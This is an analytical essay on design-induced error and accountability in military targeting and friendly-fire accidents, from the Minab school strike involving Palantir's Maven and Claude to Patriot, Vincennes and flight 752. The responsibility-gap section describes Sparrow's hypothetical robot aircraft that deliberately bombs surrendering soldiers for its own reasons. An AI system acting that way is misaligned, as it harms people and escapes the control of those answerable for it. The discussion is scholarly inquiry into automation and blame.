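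AI came under suspicion at once. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan an attack in one place. The system includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Valsania asked in an Italian newspaper article, *Massacre of girls at Minab school*, whether human error or artificial intelligence was behind the missile. Accident investigators in the 1940s gave themselves much the same choice. Central Command declined to say whether AI had played any part.

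*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) soon reported the opposite answer from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff select in advance from a list compiled over decades. Analysts had missed the new walls and the separate entrance in satellite images. They had also either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel.

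That procedure has its own weakness, because the software best at spotting changes runs only after a person has noticed one. Nobody has established whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab. Albergotti's sources were also partly describing how the military usually picks targets, which is weaker evidence than a record of how it picked this one.

The two accounts differ about Claude. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents, while Maven can suggest targets and help rank them. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software was sorting sites that people had already put on the list. In that case, it would not have added the target to the list but could have moved it up, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

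Maven's accuracy figures don't settle the matter either. Air Force Times mentions the Minab strike alongside Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures measure how well objects are recognized in images, but none of the main accounts of Minab involves software mislabeling an image of the school as a base.

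Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation, describes a local business listing and playground markings visible from space. But a program finds such things only if somebody has set it to look for them. A program that read only the military's outdated entry would have repeated the error, just as an operator may repeat a computer's error when checking it against the computer's own display.

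### The note in the wrong system

Reports published since June describe a years-old error that one person had apparently caught. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected its database entry.

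The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing information into it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2020 GAO, Congress's auditor, criticized long-standing deficiencies in the system. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. An unconnected database is an example of what James Reason called a latent condition, because it did no visible harm at Minab until somebody attacked the site.

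In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarizes the investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings. Investigators reportedly identified outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian deaths, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. The Pentagon had cut those staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the cuts had left the military unable to protect civilians adequately, according to The Intercept (2026).

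American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, staff could build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not think it was providing. The Army made a similar mistake with Patriot when it assumed, without testing, that operators would catch the computer's errors.

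After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target and flagging inconsistencies that people had missed. These additions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they are not an admission of fault.

This evidence comes from fewer sources than there are articles about it. The Los Angeles Times report appears to be a Bloomberg story, so the account of the 2019 note comes only from Bloomberg and the unnamed people who spoke to it.

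### Kevin Baker's argument

Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian in March that years of choices about the targeting process mattered more than the chatbot. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* points to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as a military facility after it had become a school.

The dates support Baker. The wall was up by 2016 and the analyst wrote the note in 2019, years before Claude existed. Without Claude in Maven, the database would still have listed the school as a naval facility.

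Baker also wrote that the targeting "ran on a system called Maven", so a minor role for the chatbot doesn't rule out a role for the rest of the software. A wrong entry is harmless until someone acts on it, and Maven helped commanders act on a great many entries in one day. It may have contributed to the deaths through speed, without misidentifying anything. But the pace came from an order for an extensive assault. With a slower program, the people who gave that order would have had to accept fewer targets, find more staff or check each target less.

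### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN's reporting is the hardest to fit into a design-based explanation. According to three of the network's sources, senior commanders overrode database alerts that information on possible Iranian targets was years old. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for someone to verify the information again. Analysts could not update all of it before the strikes began.

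This seems to contradict Bloomberg's account, because staff would have had little reason to complain that software failed to flag old intelligence if it was flagging it repeatedly. Both accounts can be true if one program warned that many records were old but Maven did not indicate that this particular record conflicted with other evidence.

If so, the warning was poor. An alert attached to hundreds of targets doesn't show which of them is a school, and people who see the same alert all day learn to dismiss it. They would have found it much harder to ignore a message that a public business listing showed a school at the address.

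But even a vague warning called for rechecking the targets, and the military could probably have done it. If rechecking a site takes an analyst four hours, which is an invented figure, 100 analysts could recheck a thousand sites in one 40-hour week, starting with those closest to homes. Albergotti writes of thousands of people who do this kind of work. Commanders might reply that a first strike has to hit everything at once, before the enemy can move. That argument is stronger for missile launchers than for a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade.

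### Whose error was it?

The idea of design-induced error best fits the officers who drew up the coordinates. Their database listed a naval facility, and the correction was in a tool the database could not read. Most competent people in their position would probably have made the same mistake, unless they too had seen the warnings. The mistake was also predictable, since GAO had criticized the system in writing six years earlier.

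Unlike a B-17 pilot who raised the wheels because he thought he was holding the flap lever, a commander who bypasses a warning about old intelligence knows that the intelligence may be wrong and accepts the risk, usually on behalf of people who have no say in it. Automation bias doesn't describe this well either, because the commander is overriding the computer's warning.

Design still affected how easily they could take that risk. American doctrine does not require target vetting, which means checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it's unclear whether Central Command did the vetting. The military could require it, or program the platform to withhold coordinates until someone has confirmed an old record. A senior commander in a hurry might still order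 an exception, but could not then blame the software.

Connecting the databases might not have saved the school. Reviewers looked at the building several times and left the entry unchanged, so the analyst's note might have had no effect even if it had reached the right system.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, blames both the institution and the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) goes further, arguing that the strike broke the laws of war and was more than a "blameless mistake".

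It would help to know how many other strikes relied on records as old as this one. Admiral Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. The Intercept disputes that Minab was the only such incident, and one remaining specialist could hardly have investigated many others. Evidence that old records led to more wrong strikes would strengthen the case against the database. If Minab was the only one, the database was more accurate than its age suggests, and the commanders' gamble was less reckless than it now looks, though no more excusable.

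### The unpublished inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry, and the command has had the findings since April. Cohen reports that the command restricted the interviews to a handful of people, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. As of early July, nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the inquiry replaced that review, partly because it had to be independent of agencies with a role in the strike. The official attributed the delay to failures that "went back years".

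The report could show whether Minab's own record carried a warning, and who saw it. Trump told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". Bloomberg reported in October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), that Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December.

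## How can investigators tell design-induced error from carelessness or malfunction?

Investigators can tell design-induced error from carelessness or malfunction mainly by comparison. They have to find out whether anyone described the flaw before the accident, whether other competent people made the same error with the same equipment, and whether the error stopped when the equipment or training changed. None of the shootdowns from the Vincennes to the Gettysburg offers all three kinds of evidence.

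Without such comparisons, skeptics have a good objection to the idea of design-induced error. Somebody designed every screen and approved every training course, so anyone who searches far enough back will find a decision that could have prevented the accident. An explanation that fits every accident can't show what was special about this one. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, comes close to conceding the point in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. She writes that all accidents have the same root cause, which is that safety controls were inadequate to prevent them, a claim that is true almost by definition.

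Blaming the operator can be just as arbitrary. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's suggestion that investigators often stop at the operator because it is difficult to trace causes back "through" a human being. *The imperfections of accident analysis* (Hollnagel and Macleod, 2019) goes further and argues that finding a cause is a psychological and social process that can never be completely free of bias. If this is right, investigators should decide what would change their minds before they look at the evidence.

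### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn investigators against it. After an accident, the one reading that mattered stands out among hundreds of others. Leveson treats phrases such as "she should have" in accident reports as signs of this bias, and advises investigators to ask why the action made sense to the person at the time.

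Critics of a design are prone to the same bias. An engineer's old request for a climb indicator looks like foresight after a crew has shot down a climbing airliner, but people forget the requests for features that turned out not to matter. Leveson's advice also has a limit, because saying that a better display would have saved the airliner is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, just like saying that the captain should have looked at the altitude.

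### Would someone else have done the same?

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, recommends the substitution test, a thought experiment he credits to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person who made the error with someone of similar training and experience, who sees events as they unfolded. If the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blame is inappropriate. Reason also suggests asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure that they would not have made the same kind of error.

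Before applying the substitution test, Reason asks whether the person intended the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a safety rule. If the person broke a rule, he also asks whether the rule was available, workable, intelligible and correct. A person who fails the substitution test may still be largely blameless if poor training or selection explains the failure, and Reason calls this a "system-induced error". His example is a technician whose bad wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in Britain. A properly trained technician would have done the job differently, but this one was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately.

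Reason rejects a culture in which nobody is to blame, because a few people are reckless. He estimates from experience that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but he gives no count.

His two questions can give opposite answers when an error is rare. A320 crews seldom confused the plane's two descent modes, so the captain at Strasbourg fails Johnston's question, because another pilot in his seat would almost certainly have set the descent correctly. But he passes the question for colleagues, because few honest pilots could be sure they would never make the mistake. For rare errors, comparing error rates on different designs, as Chapanis did with the B-17 and the C-47, is more useful.

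Passing the test shows only that the person behaved as colleagues would have. If everyone in a unit skips the same check, any replacement from that unit would skip it too, and the cause could be the display, the training or shared carelessness. A broken transponder might also mislead almost any crew, so passing doesn't rule out a malfunction. And colleagues who know the target was an airliner can't easily forget it. Investigators could reduce this problem by showing them recordings without the ending, mixed with recordings of real attacks.

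### Two methods for looking further back

Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a picture of the situation and updates that picture using feedback. Accidents often happen when the picture is wrong, as it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

An analyst using CAST first draws the organization as levels of control, from the equipment at the bottom to managers and regulators at the top. At the lowest level, the analyst lists what broke, which parts interacted dangerously and why the safeguards didn't work. The analyst then moves up one controller at a time and asks what each was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and what mistaken beliefs or pressures explain its conduct. A controller can act unsafely by giving a harmful command, omitting a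 needed one, giving one at the wrong time, or stopping one too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for causes that affect several levels, such as poor communication or gradual change, and recommends improvements.

CAST is more useful for raising questions than for answering them. When Leveson applied it to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in the Netherlands, she worked from the official report and could no longer get much of the information she needed, so she listed questions that investigators could have asked. CAST also starts from the assumption that human error is a symptom of a system that needs redesign. It has no step for testing that assumption, so a CAST analysis that ends by criticizing the design is not evidence that the design was at fault.

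The US military sorts the causes of its accidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Its categories range from the unsafe act itself, through working conditions and supervision, to the organization. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists HFACS and CAST among the four systems methods that safety researchers have used widely since 2000. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) calls human error the leading cause of the department's accidents and presents HFACS as a way to connect such errors with weaknesses in the organization.

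A coding scheme is useful only if different people code the same accident in the same way. Researchers measure this with statistics such as kappa, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

- O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 trained officers code an interview about a near-accident in aviation. The average kappa was 0.75, which is generally acceptable. But the officers agreed strongly about which factors had *not* contributed, and an average over many irrelevant codes can hide disagreement about the few that matter.
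- *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* covers 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across the scheme's 18 categories, so raters agreed much better about some kinds of cause than others.
- Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, recruited 125 safety professionals at training workshops and found the scheme reliable, both between raters and when the same person coded twice. The participants were sorting causes that someone had already identified, which is easier than finding them in the evidence from an accident.

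Even perfect agreement would not show that the raters were right, because investigators who have all learned to look for weak supervision may all report it even when it was absent.

### What would count for and against

A written warning from before the accident is good evidence of design-induced error only if it describes the error that happened. A large weapons program produces so many complaints that almost any accident will resemble one of them.

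If different crews independently make the same error, one person's carelessness becomes a less likely explanation, but investigators also need to count the crews who avoided it. The best evidence is that the error disappears after a redesign while the people and the work stay much the same, as happened when technicians put a rubber wheel on the landing-gear control.

Design is less likely to be the main cause if a part broke, if similar crews avoided the error under the same pressure, or if the person ignored clear, correct information or understood the risk and accepted it. If the error continues after a redesign, critics of the original design probably blamed the wrong flaw.

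| Case | Flaw recorded beforehand? | Same error by others? | Removed by redesign? | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, in operational tests | Three sites accepted one false missile | No, fratricides continued in 2006 tests | Broken transponder; other batteries held fire |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An engineer recalls asking for a climb indicator | None known | Experiments only | Correct altitude on the readout; the Sides did not fire |
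| McCain, 2017 | Sailors had workarounds | No count available | Mechanical throttles planned; no results known | Years of use without a major accident |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF failures logged but not reported | No other ship known to have hit a US jet | Repairs under way; no results known | IFF malfunction; captain had contrary information |
| Minab, 2026 | Auditors criticized the database in 2020 | Several reviews reportedly left the entry unchanged | New checks added; no results known | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings |

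The Patriot case has the best-documented earlier warnings, but its three sites were sharing reports, so their errors count as fewer than three independent errors. The Gettysburg case is the closest to an ordinary malfunction. Choosing a single cause for Minab would obscure the distinction between the people who relied on the database and the commanders.

The redesign column has the weakest evidence in every row. The claim that better equipment would have prevented these deaths is still mostly a prediction.

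### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

At about 2:00 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for a US drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the Americans to hit back, so it placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran and put their crews on the highest alert, but it left the airspace over the capital open.

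Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran for Kyiv at 6:12, nearly an hour late because the airline had to unload baggage to meet the weight limit. It followed a normal route. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) describes the next few minutes, mostly from Iranian reports. At 6:13:56 the operator of a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile launcher, classified the plane as a threat. He tried to notify his coordination center 23 seconds later, got no reply, and fired after another 20 seconds. He fired a second missile half a minute later. The plane crashed at 6:18, killing all 176 people on board.

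Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane, then attributed the disaster to "human error". In July, Iran's civil aviation authority said the launcher's crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings off by 107 degrees. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes the authority as saying this mistake "initiated a hazard chain". The final report, in March 2021, gave the misalignment as 105 degrees.

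The error matters because it made a departing airliner look like something arriving from the direction of Iraq. Binnie (2020), writing for the defense publisher Janes, reports a false bearing of 52 degrees, which the crew took to mean an approach from the southwest. That makes sense if 52 degrees was the plane's apparent direction of travel, since an aircraft flying northeast comes from the southwest. Subtracting the 107-degree error from 52 gives -55, or 305 degrees on a compass, which is northwest, the direction flight 752 actually flew from the airport.

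But missile experts told the Canadian team that the launcher's misalignment should not have affected the operator's view of the plane's height or speed. The plane was climbing, and he took it for an incoming cruise missile. The team didn't know how precisely the launcher displayed altitude, so it could not judge how easily he could have seen the climb.

The equipment may have given him little other information. According to the same experts, such displays typically show an unidentified object only as an icon, so an airliner and a missile can look alike. The launcher's Russian IFF system may have been unable to communicate with a civilian transponder, because the two can use different radio bands. If so, it would have received no reply even from an airliner whose transponder was working. A camera on the launcher might have picked up the plane's flashing lights at night, but nobody outside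 Iran knows whether the operator used it. His launcher had a crew of three or four, and Iran has not explained what the others did.

### What Canada found beyond the radar

Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct, except for the operator's, as outside their task. Kathy Fox, who chaired Canada's transport safety board, said their final report "says what happened, but doesn't address the why", according to The National's *Canada’s Transport Safety Board questions Iran’s final report*.

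The Government of Canada's team asked why nobody had caught the misalignment. The launcher had been in place for about six hours, and nine other flights had left the airport that night. If the launcher was misaligned and switched on, each flight would have appeared in the wrong place, and the operator's superiors should have noticed. Iran answered that the error arose when the crew moved the launcher 100 meters at 4:54, and that the launcher stayed on standby until five minutes before flight 752 took off. The Canadians found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would have left its launcher on standby. They also doubted that such a short move would normally have required a new alignment. If Iran's account is true, however, the superiors had much less chance to notice the error.

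Iran had judged that there was a low risk of mistaking an airliner leaving Tehran for an enemy. Its only safeguard was to require military approval for each departure. The military had approved flight 752, but Iran has never shown that anyone told the launcher's crew. The radio link to the coordination center may have been overloaded. Iran also gave airlines no warning, although it closed some routes near the Iraqi border.

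Canada wasn't neutral, since the dead included 55 of its citizens and 30 permanent residents, and it was preparing to seek reparations. Its team had classified intelligence but no access to the launcher, its recordings or the crew. Its criticism that the airspace was left open rests on public facts and is very strong. The finding that commanders missed repeated chances to correct the radar depends on when the launcher was switched on, which only Iran can document.

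### Does design excuse the operator?

According to Iran, the operator was under orders to hold fire unless the center authorized a launch. Under Reason's procedure, investigators would therefore ask whether he broke a rule before applying the substitution test. The order was clear and applied even if the center did not reply. It may have been unworkable for a crew who thought a missile would reach them within seconds, but investigators would have to show that. The second missile makes the operator's conduct harder to excuse, although he may still have believed that he was under attack.

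The evidence about the order comes from a government with reason to blame a junior soldier. The Canadians found nothing to contradict it, and thought it very unlikely that the operator had authority to fire on his own. They also heard that he might have been an instructor on the system. If so, inexperience would explain less, and his failure to notice the misalignment would be more worrying.

Bode and Watts include flight 752 among their four studies of how people and machines interact in air defense. The case differs from Patriot because, in the published accounts, the operator classified the plane himself. He may have trusted a faulty direction reading, but there is no evidence that a computer identified the plane to him as a missile.

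At 3:40 that morning, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a written notice barring American airlines from Iranian airspace because of the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification". The notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline. It warned of this kind of accident two and a half hours in advance, but it concerned the military situation and did not mention launchers losing their north alignment. There is no public evidence that other Iranian crews made the same error, and Iran has not described any specific correction.

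Thinking about design is still useful here because it raises questions that Iran's report left out, such as why a launcher beside an international airport had no dependable way to recognize an airliner. But treating the open airspace as one more "latent condition" would excuse too much. Senior officials knowingly kept airliners flying past missile crews they had just put on alert, and no confusing display led them to do so. They accepted the risk for passengers who had not been told of it. Who should answer for that decision is a separate question from what caused the operator's mistake.

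### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued the same day, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" that were under attack from Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

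Unnamed sources later told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had probably shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays a report that a single jet may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this when he wrote. CENTCOM's earlier wording may have been accurate, since it did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air, but many readers would have pictured a ground battery and a repeat of the Patriot accidents. A fighter pilot has different displays, training and chances to look at the target than a missile crew on the ground, so anyone who had used the shootdown in March as evidence about ground-based systems would have had to withdraw it if the later account was right.

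On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near Oman after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles toward ships and US forces around the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" in a preliminary assessment, according to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. Slayton adds that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet and that the full investigation was still open.

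First accounts of such events have often been unreliable, as were the early statements about the Tornado, the Vincennes and flight 752. Commanders sometimes have to act before a full inquiry is finished, but they can warn other crews about a possible IFF problem without announcing that it caused the accident.

"Incorrect targeting" describes what happened to the F-16 but not why. The phrase could describe a pilot ignoring a friendly reply on the display, a transponder failing to send one, or software attaching the reply to the wrong aircraft. To distinguish these, investigators will need the recordings from both jets and an account of what the other crew saw before they fired, if they fired at all.

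## If the system is at fault, who answers for the deaths?

When an automated weapon kills the wrong people, usually either the officers closest to the error are held responsible or nobody is. Armed forces have punished captains and sailors after some of these accidents. But there seems to be no public record of a penalty for anyone who designed or bought the equipment, and American law makes the manufacturers very hard to sue. This lack of accountability is a serious objection to explaining deaths as design-induced error. If designers, buyers, trainers and commanders each contributed to a death, each can blame the others, and the victims' families may find that nobody is answerable to them.

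### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that people usually respond to it badly, by blaming either whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether that official had acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) shows how strict this test can be. Ignorance doesn't excuse officials who should have known better, and they can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were probable. Army officials who knew from tests that Patriot sometimes mislabeled aircraft, and who left this out of crew training, could therefore share responsibility for the Tornado shootdown even if none of them foresaw it.

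Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one official, it would excuse every possible replacement too, and nobody would be responsible for something that people plainly did. James Reason's substitution test clears an operator if a similar person would have acted the same way. This is compatible with Thompson's argument if the test is about what a person could have known. Any crew might fire at a friendly jet that their screen shows as a missile, and their ignorance is a real excuse. But if any procurement official would have approved a confusing display to protect a budget, that shows only that the temptation was common and doesn't excuse the official who approved it.

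Even a thorough search may not find enough individual blame to match the harm. Thompson accepts that the damage from an organizational disaster can exceed the sum of everyone's personal faults. The Vincennes killed 290 people, and no known mistake in the design of its displays was nearly that grave.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were making the problem worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the four barriers to accountability she described. Software has many makers, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it could be guilty, and companies own software while disclaiming liability for the harm it does. Patriot adds a further difficulty because its software met its specification, so there was no bug for anyone to admit to.

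### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, worries about a future in which the machine makes the decision. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft has made no targeting error and has its own reasons, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners. Sparrow asks who should stand trial. The more the machine's choices are its own, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible.

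Other philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks it would make such weapons unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths. He considers this the minimum respect owed to an enemy, and says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that in some accidents no one can justly be blamed, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

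Patriot and Aegis do not have a responsibility gap in this sense. Sparrow himself writes that weapons which merely pursue a target without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. People wrote and approved the rules by which Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile. Responsibility was difficult to assign because many people each had a small share of it, whereas in Sparrow's example nobody has any.

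Some of Sparrow's critics reply that even a very capable weapon is only a tool, so the commander who chooses to use it is responsible for what it does. This argument depends on the commander knowing roughly how often the weapon makes mistakes and in what conditions. It is weak in the case of Patriot before 2003, because information about known errors never reached the people using the equipment.

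### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist M. C. Elish had the opposite worry, that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator was the person nearest to the failure but had only limited control over it.

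One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, were misled, and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Headlines blamed human error, and one news agency mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end of its story.

Elish finds a subtler version of the problem in the rules for certifying aircraft autopilots. Under these rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. Patriot's developers divided responsibility in a similar way when they left the operators to catch the computer's errors.

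Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be blamed more often when an accident becomes public immediately. But she chose her examples to illustrate the idea and studied mainly American news coverage, so her article can't show how often this happens or how often it affects a legal outcome.

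One of her cases did end in court. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize the woman, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

According to an essay on AIhub, operators also prevent most failures, but this work goes unnoticed and the AI gets the credit for being reliable. Sailors' workarounds for the type of bridge controls on the John S. McCain are an example. If buyers count only accidents, this extra work makes the equipment look better than it is, and a crew that fails to do it looks unusually careless.

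### Who was punished

| Incident | Deaths | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | None; the defense secretary rejected a letter of censure for one officer |
| Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994 | 26 | A court-martial acquitted one officer from the radar plane; others received administrative penalties |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |
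| McCain, 2017 | 10 | The captain and a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty; the Navy also removed the fleet commander |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 176 | An Iranian military court sentenced ten people, one of them to ten years in prison |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | The Navy replaced the captain; it withheld any other penalties |

General Crist wanted a mild letter of censure for the Vincennes's anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer who had kept pressing the wrong buttons, but Defense Secretary Carlucci rejected even that. The Navy later gave Captain Rogers a medal for his time in command of the ship. Many Iranians saw the medal as an insult, although its citation did not mention the airliner.

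After the second Patriot shootdown, the Army's board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a formal reprimand from a general, which can end a military career. According to Hawley, the board thought the director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had acted as they were trained, and he called the board's reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias".

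His objection is convincing about the order to ready the launchers, because the equipment turned it into an order to fire. But the board criticized the director for failing to stop the missile in flight. Whether that criticism was fair depends on what the screens showed during the flight and how many seconds the director had to act. Hawley doesn't describe the board's evidence, and the Army has classified the report.

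The Navy initially charged the McCain's captain with negligent homicide but dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. A judge demoted the chief petty officer who had been responsible for training sailors on the steering controls. The chief is a better example of a moral crumple zone than the captain, because a chief petty officer has no say in which controls the Navy installs or how long it allows for training. A captain has wide authority over a ship and accepts responsibility for it on taking command.

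The Gettysburg's captain is a harder case. TWZ reports that investigators listed the faulty identification equipment and the crew's poor proficiency among the circumstances of the shootdown, but held that he could have understood and reduced both. They added that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The Navy removed the names and any punishments from the published report, and a senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

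Cooper and colleagues would probably call this incomplete accountability. They draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. The Gettysburg's officers had to explain themselves to the Navy. But the public, including sailors on other ships with the same flaw, can't tell who answered for what.

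These penalties bear little relation to the number of deaths. The US Navy court-martialed two people over the deaths of ten sailors on the McCain, but nobody over the deaths of 290 people on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The Navy may punish people more severely for killing Americans than for killing foreigners. Another possible explanation is that the McCain collided with a tanker in peacetime, while the Vincennes was in a gunfight, and armed forces give more latitude to people who believe they are under attack. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

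Contractors and procurement officials rarely appear in the inquiries, as Ding noted of the Vincennes report. After the Gettysburg's mistake, the Navy's investigators faulted the crew, while the senior officer who briefed reporters called the suppliers' work correcting Aegis software "very impressive". Investigators ordered to examine a ship or a battery have little reason to look at its software contract.

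### Why the lawsuits failed

Lieutenant David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer over the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water pressure and had a handle blocked by other equipment. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to approve the legal defense the company relied on, but returned the case to the appeals court to clarify its ruling.

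Under this defense, a company is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess officials who make this choice. It also expected contractors to pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. The majority required the warning because companies would otherwise have a reason to hide risks.

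The defense is strongest when a death results from design-induced error. A family can argue that the equipment did not meet its specification if a part broke, but not if the equipment did exactly what the government approved. The Army already knew of Patriot's labeling errors, so the manufacturer may have had nothing left to disclose about them.

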